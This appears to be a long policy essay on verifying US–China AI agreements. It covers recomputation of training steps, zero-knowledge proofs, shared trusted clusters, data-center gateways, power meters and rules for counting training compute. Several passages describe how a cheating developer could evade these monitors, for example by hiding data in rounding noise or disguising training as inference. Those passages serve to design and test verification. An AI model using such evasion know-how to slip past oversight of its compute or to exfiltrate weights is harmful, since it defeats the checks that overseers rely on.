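Another option is to eliminate the noise. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order and gives identical results on Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors. They used it to train Open-1B on 400 billion tokens of text, which took 48 Nvidia H100 chips about 28 days. When interruptions forced them to go back to an earlier snapshot, they compared hashes to check that the repeated steps matched the first attempt. They have published the data, code and snapshots, so anyone can repeat a step on their own computer and look for an exact match.

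An exact match leaves a forger no margin to exploit, but the fixed order slows training somewhat, and a developer has to adopt the software before training begins. Open-1B is also far smaller than the projects an AI agreement would cover. Badash and colleagues describe an earlier alternative by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in which the program rounds intermediate results so that small differences do not build up.

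Liu and Sharma try to reduce how much training must be repeated. Their software fingerprints the weights after every step. It is designed so that a hidden change either alters the fingerprint or affects so many weights that occasional replays are likely to catch it. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19 percent longer. But the fast version depends on a scrambled program on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. They built the software for an academic leaderboard, where that assumption may be reasonable, but it is a weak assumption about a state.

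### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing the model. In a common design, the prover translates the computation into equations between polynomials, commits to the values in them and answers questions about randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from a vastly larger set, a false equation will almost certainly fail. The prover also mixes in random values so that its answers reveal only whether the equations hold.

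Cryptographic proofs of training would be ideal for rivals, since neither would have to trust the other's hardware, but they are very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 80,957 steps one after another, the length of the Open-1B run, would take more than two years, even for such a small model. Liu and Sharma cite a newer system that needs less than a second per step at that size, which would cut the total to under a day. But Open-1B has about 160 times as many parameters as the image model, and frontier models are far larger.

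Restricting which weights the developer may train also helps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only a small set of added weights. Its method takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove a training step that processes 2,048 tokens, and checking the proof takes a fraction of a second on a laptop. Most steps in the Open-1B run processed about 2,300 times as many tokens.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation that training proofs require by proving a finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The proving time therefore doesn't depend on the length of the training run. They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these figures by adding up separate measurements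 of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer.

Such a proof could support a treaty that capped scores on tests of dangerous skills, because it would tie the score to a particular model. It would not show how much compute the developer had used. The developer also has to see the questions, and a government may be reluctant to give a rival its questions about biological weapons.

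Proving every answer a model gives customers is also far from practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. For now, recomputation is therefore the more realistic method for large training runs.

### Where the repeated work would run

Recomputation requires somebody to rerun part of a secret model. The developer can fake a match if this happens on its own machines, and the verifier can copy the model if it happens on the verifier's. Shavit proposes using a separate cluster. The developer checks that the cluster cannot communicate with the outside and has no permanent storage, then loads the transcript. The cluster runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

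Designers of information barriers for nuclear warheads faced the same problem. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the cluster. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the chips, because it needs to trust their output. The prover would control the building, and its staff would supervise the verifier's operators, search them as they leave, limit how much information gets out and block radio signals, perhaps by putting the whole cluster in a metal enclosure.

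Under this arrangement, the prover does not need to know exactly what is inside the verifier's chips, as long as nothing can leave the building. That makes the cluster easier to accept than a foreign device in every server rack. The prover would still face the risk of bribed staff, but it already faces that risk in its own data centers.

The cluster could also be fairly small. If a developer used 10,000 chips for 100 days, a cluster of 500 similar chips could repeat 1 percent of the work in 20 days. The two governments would have to secure one building very well, which is more realistic than securing every data center to the same standard. Even so, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and include it among the projects governments would have to start early.

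The choice of chips brings back part of the trust problem. Approximate comparisons work best when the cluster uses the same hardware as the data center. To check a model trained on Chinese accelerators, American inspectors might have to rely on Chinese chips, which they would have reason to doubt. Software like Gensyn's would let them use any supported hardware they trusted. Badash and colleagues offer another option for models trained on Nvidia chips. According to Xia and colleagues, this method reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, though such processors are much slower at this work.

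*Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes running the checks inside protected modes on ordinary servers instead. That avoids building a special cluster, but the verifier would again have to trust the company that made the hardware.

### What rivals could develop together

Researchers in both countries already work on these protocols and read each other's results. Xia and colleagues at Shenzhen University built on proof-of-learning and discuss Open-1B. Liang and several of his colleagues are at Peking University, and others work in Singapore. The protocols contain no secrets, and anyone can test them on a public model. An American team could attack a Chinese protocol without visiting China or revealing anything about an American model. Publication is enough for this part of the work, and a joint team would add little.

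However, the two governments would have to agree early on a format for the records. A developer that did not save the right snapshots during training cannot honestly produce them afterwards without repeating the run. If Washington and Beijing wanted the option of checking the models of 2028, their developers would need to know what to save before training began.

Rival states would also gain from measuring rounding noise together. The margin of error depends on how much runs differ when nobody cheats, and each side knows its own chips best. If a government alone supplied the measurements for its chips, it could exaggerate the noise to give itself more room to cheat. Engineers from both countries could prevent this by running the same public model on each type of chip and recording the differences, without exposing either side's own models.

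The case for joint work is strongest for the trusted cluster, because it cannot function unless both sides control part of it. The two countries could begin with a few dozen chips and a public model. One team would falsify some of the training records and the other would try to find the false ones, while guards from the first team tried to stop any data from leaving the building. Because the model is public, neither country would lose a secret if the security failed.

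## Monitoring devices that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose catching work a developer hasn't declared with a gateway at the edge of the data center that fingerprints everything entering or leaving. A cheater could still run a secret job inside, but would have trouble getting the results out.

The edge of a cluster is a convenient place to monitor because relatively little data crosses it. Baker and colleagues discuss taps on the links between AI chips or servers, where a single tap might receive between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds. By contrast, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a whole cluster of 100,000 chips answering customers' questions sends out about 40 gigabytes per second.

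### The path of a message through the gateway

Computers divide a message into packets. Each packet has contents and a header, which holds addresses and technical values such as port numbers. The gateway handles an outgoing message like this:

1. It overwrites any header value that the sender was free to choose, because a cheater could use such choices as a code. A table of the original values keeps the connection working.
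2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no hidden signal.
3. A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes, through a separate optical fiber.
4. The prover keeps the full traffic, and both sides record when each hash arrived.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover delivers the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same hash.

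If enough checks succeed, and the declared work would have kept the chips busy, the prover had little capacity left for a hidden job.

The new header values have to be random, because outsiders could hijack connections that used predictable ones. But anyone who controlled the random values could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together with the same kind of coin-flip protocol that could choose which training steps to audit. Here they combine two strings of bits into one that has a 1 wherever the two differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. They prepare these values in bulk beforehand so that no packet has to wait for a coin flip.

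### How each side checks the other's processor

The verifier needs to know that the hashes are correct, and the prover needs to know that nothing else leaves with them. The verifier can supply the processor that computes the hashes, so it has no reason to doubt them. The prover doesn't have to trust that processor, because a passive optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover computes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with that copy. Any extra data would show up as a difference.

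A rigged processor could still signal through the timing or physical properties of the light. The prover therefore adds a device that reads the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's hardware. Each side relies on its own processor and can see everything the other's processor sends.

The only parts that both sides have to trust are optical components with no computing logic. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the simplest splitter as fused strands of glass fiber that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with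 extremely simple circuits.

The two sides do have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify it by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful passages of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Sending ten tokens at a time, or hashing 100 packets together, would prevent this.

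### Remaining leaks and the cost

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centers that serve customers. Monitoring training is harder, and Cankaya expects it to require either a perimeter around the whole cluster used for a training run or taps on the fast internal links. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at those speeds. The gateway also cannot detect undeclared data centers.

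The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Recomputation usually has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding, and a prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheater controls every answer, but it is still far too much for an agreement meant to stop secret models from leaving.

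Exact recomputation would close this leak. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce every rounding error if the prover records its software versions, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests it processed at once. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimized for speed. Deliberate errors and interruptions would still leak about a kilobit per day. That is too little to steal a model, but it could carry the answer to a short question.

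Nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They point out that other engineers have built devices that clean up packet headers at that higher speed, and that stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labor. The demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server.

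Storing the evidence would also be affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the prover would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic per year, and the verifier up to 200 petabytes of hashes. At early 2026 prices, disks for the prover's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues deliberately assumed a very wasteful one token per packet, so the real figures could be far lower.

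### Power meters and bandwidth limits

A power meter is a much simpler device, and it can detect work whose results never leave the building. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) measured the current flowing to an AI chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Software learned from 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training is easiest to recognize when the optimizer updates the weights.

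A monitor that is 97 percent accurate would still make many errors if it ran continuously. It would take 17,280 five-second readings of each chip per day, and if it mislabeled 3 percent of them, it would make about 500 errors. An inspector would therefore have to judge longer stretches of work and look for repeated signs of training.

Gargiulo also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector that had learned from the other disguises, but not the one under test, caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of the four and did less well on the fourth. These results are encouraging, but Gargiulo does not present the test as comprehensive. A state could experiment privately on its own chips until it found a disguise that worked, and the meter's designers might never see it.

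Other researchers are trying different kinds of evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the computers report about themselves, and its dataset includes 59 training programs disguised as other work. Such readings need no external probe, but the verifier would need a secure way to get them from the prover's machines. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the monitor learns what the declared work looks like from separate recordings and needs no examples of training or of disguises. This approach suits a cheater who might invent new disguises, but the recordings came from the same chip and probe as the test. An inspector would also have to know how much honest readings vary between chips.

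Bandwidth limits would slow some forms of cheating rather than detect them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the adjustments that groups have to exchange to train one model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code.

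Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token is sent in a 200-byte message. The group then needs a link that carries about 51 megabytes per second. If several groups trained a 70-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, each might have to send 140 gigabytes after every step, which would take about 46 minutes over that link. A run of 80,957 steps, the length of the Open-1B run, would take seven years.

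Cheaters could train in other ways, however. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measures can withstand deliberate evasion, since researchers will probably find better ways to train across slow connections. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that a cheater can already train with far less bandwidth if it accepts a moderately worse model for the same compute. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside a single group, and Open-1B needed only 48 chips. It would hamper honest operators too, because they often move large amounts of data between groups to answer questions efficiently.

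### Pilots, as their builders describe them

Two companies say they are testing parts of such systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking a model's answers.

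The same post describes a testbed with H100 servers run by the startup Lucid Computing. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the post gives no results from either pilot. It also doesn't name the government funding the red team, which a foreign state would want to know before relying on the findings.

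Amodo has published measurements for a related tool, the memory wipe, which would leave a hidden job nowhere to store its model. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey explains that the prover fills its machines' memory with numbers calculated from a seed that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so a machine that had kept something else in its memory would fail.

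Amodo estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The company corrected its first published figures because the calculation left out part of the security requirement.

Outside researchers can also try their equipment in a real facility. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. The site has none of the fast connections used for training and does not guarantee AI chips, so researchers can use it to test cabling, power meters and access controls, but not to test monitoring of a large cluster.

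### A smaller role for joint work

If each side can supply its own processors and check what the other side's processors send, engineers from the two countries don't have to build the gateway together. They need a common standard for the hash function, the number of packets in each hash, the header values to overwrite and the number of chips behind each gateway. The two governments could then develop their own components in parallel.

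Joint design could make the secure facility that repeats the work less secure. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the facility only if they agreed. This protection fails if all three share a flaw, so Cankaya wants them to have different supply chains and little code in common. Engineers who designed all three clusters together could easily repeat the same mistake in each.

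The clusters could still use fast AI chips that their owner distrusts. A small trusted device would give such a chip the inputs of a computation but not the result that the prover claimed, then compare the chip's output with that claim. A rigged chip could not fake a match because it would not know the claimed result. American inspectors could therefore check work done on Chinese accelerators without trusting the accelerators that repeat it.

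Joint testing remains necessary because systems also fail when nobody is cheating. A hash may not match because of a software bug or a random memory error. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it excused them all, a cheater could blame malfunctions. Cankaya wants the parties to find out beforehand what typically causes false alarms, and to agree on a procedure for disclosing more information in steps until they can tell an error from a violation. Neither country can do this alone, since some failures will arise only when the two countries' equipment is connected.

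### Guarding the building

The design works only if all data leaving the cluster passes through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to physical security, which MIRI examines separately. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and accepts that a few kilobits per second might still escape. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the monitored cluster, but that figure comes from a three-week study of the literature. The study also leaves open whether even taking servers apart would reveal everything a state could hide in them.

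The secure facility needs stricter protection because it contains computers that the verifier controls and that work directly on the prover's models and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the facility might fill only three server racks.

Both sides also have to trust the people who guard the equipment. Cankaya expects continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data center and of every device they handle. MIRI suggests using guards from several countries, and inspection teams whose members come from different organizations and watch one another.

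## Shared rules for counting training compute

Two governments could agree on which chips were used, for how long and for what, and still disagree about whether a training run broke a limit. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is the same for both only if they count the same operations. The Cold War dispute over the seismic correction term was similar. Recomputation can test whether a developer's records are true, but the two sides first have to agree on how to calculate total compute from them.

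### Counting from the model or from the hardware

One method starts from the model. For each token it processes, a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time, performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

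training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform in theory, and utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, and works through examples from real but unnamed models. Training one model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5×10²² FLOP. Another model had only 600 million parameters but used more compute, 1.3×10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. For a third model, the Commission started from 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.5×10²³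 FLOP.

Utilization is the weak point of the hardware method, because outsiders can rarely observe it. For Gensyn's public model Open-1B, with 1.6 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, the model-based formula gives 3.8×10²¹ FLOP. But 48 H100 chips running for 28 days at the Commission's peak speed would perform about 1.1×10²³ operations, 30 times as many. Gensyn's software gives up some speed for exact repeatability, and the chips presumably ran far below their peak. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not have worked out the actual utilization.

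The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, leaves out utilization in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Its hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed. The Forum considers the model-based method more precise and suggests the hardware method for a first look. Counting at peak speed overstates the compute, but that can be useful in a treaty, because if a cluster could not have reached the limit even at full speed, nobody needs to check how efficiently it ran.

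### One run with two totals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A larger "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Engineers call this distillation, and the teacher's text is synthetic data. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the new model generates 20 trillion tokens of trial answers, a program scores them, and the developer updates the weights on the most useful answers, which total 2 trillion tokens. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with about six for training.

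| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6.0×10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement-learning updates on 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹² | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| Writing 20 trillion tokens of trial answers | 2 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹³ | 4.0×10²⁴ |
| Teacher writing 2 trillion tokens | 2 × 4×10¹¹ × 2×10¹² | 1.6×10²⁴ |

Only the first two stages change the model's weights, and together they take 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the text brings the total to 1.28×10²⁵ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could honestly report being well within the limit or 28 percent over it, depending on whether text generation counts.

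Suppose all this work ran on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilization. The cluster would perform 4×10¹⁸ operations per second and take 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days, to reach the larger total. An inspector who counted those 37 days at peak speed would get 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the lowest figure. At peak speed the cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 12 days, so an inspector using the quick check could clear only runs shorter than that.

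### What the current rules count

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties but no ban. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins.

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Under this rule, the invented run comes to 1.28×10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. But the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, this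 exception would let the developer bring the count back to 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP by publishing everything the two models wrote.

The Commission also accepts an estimate if the developer honestly believes it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that used 1.28×10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.9×10²⁴ in good faith and stay below the threshold. That margin is tolerable in a law that decides which companies must assess their risks, but a treaty cap would need a much smaller one.

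The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and a narrower count of only the compute that directly updates the model. It first proposed 10²² FLOP as an example, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission explains that the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it decided the rules should not cover.

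California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The statute gives no formula and does not mention synthetic data. Lawyers could argue over whether "reinforcement learning" covers writing trial answers or only the updates. If every figure in the invented run were ten times larger, the updates would total 7.2×10²⁵ operations and the updates plus trial answers 1.12×10²⁶, so the law would apply only if the trial answers counted.

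The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature has since dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause. The definition in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's.

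A cost test would be a poor basis for a treaty because prices change over time and differ between countries. The invented chips would need 69 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilization. That would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but $69 million at $1. California and New York also reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that makes no sense for a government laboratory.

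The table compares how these rules treat the items most likely to cause disputes.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unpublished synthetic data | Counts it, including rejected text | No rule | No rule |
| Training the teacher model | Leaves it out | No rule | No rule |
| Discarded training runs | Leaves them out if only people learned from them | Leaves them out | No rule |
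| Calculations repeated to save memory | Leaves them out | Leaves them out | No rule |
| Number precision | Counts every operation equally | Counts every operation equally | No weighting by precision |
| Permitted error | 30 percent | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent | No rule |

China wrote none of these rules, and an agreement with it would also have to fit the definitions that Chinese regulators and developers use. Treaty proposals differ even more than the laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, and only four give compute limits. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a second proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷. The invented run would be illegal under the strictest limit and legal under the loosest, while under the 10²⁵ limit its legality would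 depend on the counting rule.

Two of the proposals would also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The invented cluster's peak speed is exactly equal to the lower cap. Inspectors could check a speed cap by counting chips and multiplying by the peak speed of each, without knowing what the chips had done. A speed cap would therefore avoid most disputes about how to count training compute, but it could also restrict data centers used only to answer customers' questions, unless the agreement exempted them.

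### The disputed items

Exclusions that suit a regulator can make verification harder, because someone has to check that each one applies. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, leaves out discarded runs because they contribute nothing directly to the final model. That is reasonable for measuring the model, but before an inspector can accept that a run was discarded, the developer has to show that neither the run's weights nor its output went into the final model. The European Commission does count a run whose weights the developer later merges into another model. A treaty could count every large run, including failures. Honest developers would lose part of their allowance to failed experiments, but inspectors would need to know much less about how the model was developed.

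Distillation is harder to count. If the invented teacher had trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the larger total for the new model. Leaving out the teacher's training avoids counting it again for every model that learns from the teacher, and a treaty would normally cover the teacher separately. But it would not if the teacher predated the agreement or belonged to a company in a third country. A developer who bought the text from another company might not know how many parameters the teacher had, and so could not calculate the compute used to generate it. New York's abandoned clause avoided this problem by covering the distilled model directly, and a treaty could do the same with a limit in FLOP instead of dollars.

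Both the Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. AI chips can calculate with numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they process shorter numbers faster. Precision doesn't affect a count based on the model, but it can distort one based on hardware. If a chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, an inspector who wrongly assumes 16 bits will count only half the operations. The inspector would have to verify the precision or assume the fastest setting. Some newer chips have designs so unlike Nvidia's that their advertised speeds are hard to compare.

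The simple formula is misleading for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6×10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only those in use gives 3×10²⁴, one-twentieth as much. The smaller figure is right. The Commission offers the factor of six only for some large dense language models. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Engineers from two countries could agree on this method quickly, but a verifier would then need to know something about the model's internal structure.

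Chips also perform operations that the rules don't count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. In a dense model, repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a chip that counted its own operations would report a third more than the Commission and the Forum count. If the two countries relied on such chips, they would have to agree on how to convert the chips' counts into the legal total.

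The Commission treats a model as the same model for its entire life, so training its developer does after release still counts, but testing does not. Another company that trains the model further takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A treaty would have to add up the compute each company uses, because a state could have several companies train one model in turn.

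Answering customers' questions is not training, but it is the same kind of work, on the same chips, as writing trial answers for reinforcement learning. Under a rule like the Commission's, whether that work counts depends on what the developer does with the text later. A power meter that can distinguish training from ordinary use could not tell these two jobs apart, because both look like ordinary use. Developers can also often improve a finished model's results without any training by letting it reason longer before it answers, and a training cap does not limit that.

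### Compute as a weakening proxy

Even with a perfect count, the two governments would not know how dangerous a model is. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long initial run on general data, took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI argues that this relationship has been breaking down as developers rely more on distillation, synthetic data and further training in reasoning, much of which current rules often fail to count. In the invented run, pre-training makes up only 47 percent of the larger total.

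Counting more stages would fix part of the problem, but better algorithms would still make training compute a weaker proxy for ability. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year. Three years after a treaty capped training compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could legally build a model that would have taken 8×10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed.

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Hooker (2024) would avoid them because they are poor proxies for risk, while others would combine them with closer measures of risk. The paper notes that training compute is easy to measure but may be only weakly related to risk. Data on how people use a released model may be much more informative, but is hard to obtain.

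*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny. The main defense of it is practical, since regulators can quantify compute early in a model's development and outsiders can verify it. This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, as the EU does. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still classify that model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

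The defense is weaker for a treaty that bans all training above a compute limit and allows all training below it. Both countries would have a strong reason to build the most capable models they could with the permitted compute, so the cap could speed up the search for better algorithms. The treaty would therefore need a way to lower the limit over time. The European Commission can already adjust its threshold to keep up with algorithms and hardware, and the California Legislature requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. One of California's criteria is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and a treaty would need that verification even more than a state law does.

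Regulators and treaty negotiators may want to move the threshold in opposite directions, though. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed such a threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator with that many models to supervise may want to raise it, while a treaty meant to hold back capabilities would have to lower it. Each reduction would probably require both governments' consent, so they would do better to agree on a schedule of reductions at the start.

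*Training Compute Thresholds* also discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. This would track capability more closely than a raw count. But to verify it, each side would have to learn how efficient the other's algorithms are, and algorithms are among the secrets developers guard most carefully.

### How safe joint work on counting would be

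Counting rules are probably the safest part of verification for rivals to develop together. They fall under protocols, the area that Bucknall and colleagues rated least risky. Negotiators can write them without seeing a chip design or a model, and much of the groundwork is public. They also contain little to steal, because everyone they bind has to know them.

The negotiations could still reveal some information. If a delegation fought hard to exempt one training method, other governments might infer that its developers depended on it. Governments could also try to write the rules in their own industry's favor, as Bucknall and colleagues warn about standards in general. For example, a country whose developers relied heavily on distillation would gain from a rule that left out the teacher model's compute. Although writing the rules reveals little, applying them may require a developer to disclose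 a model's size and the amount of its training data.

Joint work is also harder to avoid for counting rules than for devices. A country can design a power meter alone and offer it to the other, but a shared limit needs both sides' agreement. Even if one side drafted the whole text, the other would have to accept every exclusion in it. Such rules are unfinished even within the EU, where the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points to a need for standardized ways of estimating compute, especially for complex model designs.

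Because so little is at stake, success with counting rules would be weak evidence that the same two governments could build a tamper-proof enclosure together. Shared rules would still remove a likely cause of false accusations, and the first steps need few resources. Engineers from both countries could each calculate the training compute of Open-1B from its published records, using both methods, and work out why their answers differed. They could then train one public model on American and Chinese chips and publish the utilization they measured. Because the model would be public, neither government would have a reason to withhold the results, as Washington did with the Soviet test yields.

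## Whether shared knowledge of verification helps a cheater

Counting rules give a cheater little to exploit, but detectors have blind spots, and anyone who helps build a detector learns where they are. A government that plans to cheat can ask its engineers what they learned. The objection to joint development is that the United States and China would each be training the people best placed to defeat the system.

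The objection that shared knowledge helps a cheater counts against joint work only if a partner learns something it wouldn't have found out anyway. Under a reciprocal treaty, each country would have the finished devices in its own data centers and could experiment with them. The harm also has to outweigh the partner's contribution, which may include noticing weaknesses that the other country's engineers missed.

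Baker and colleagues write that openness lets outsiders test a tool and trust it, but can help a prover fool it, especially if the designers have too little time to secure it fully. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. The choice depends on whether the detail concerns a tool's design, its sensitivity and sampling rate, the flaws that testers find in it, or the methods for finding undeclared compute.

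### The design

In the 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies his principle to computer security and warns that relying on a secret design can create a false sense of security. Modern encryption follows the principle by making the method public and keeping only the key secret, so users who lose a key can replace it without redesigning the system.

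Knowing the design of a verification protocol helps a cheater very little when the verifier repeats randomly chosen steps of a training run. The random choice serves the same purpose as a secret key in encryption. A Chinese engineer who helped write the protocol would know how the verifier draws the steps but not which ones it will draw, because the random numbers don't exist until the developer has sealed its records.

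Governments also can't count on keeping a design secret. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already obtained much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. Secrecy doesn't remove flaws either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Open designs may get more scrutiny, although these examples don't prove that they are safer. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees described a laboratory that does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because it is easier to study and its developers are more willing to make changes.

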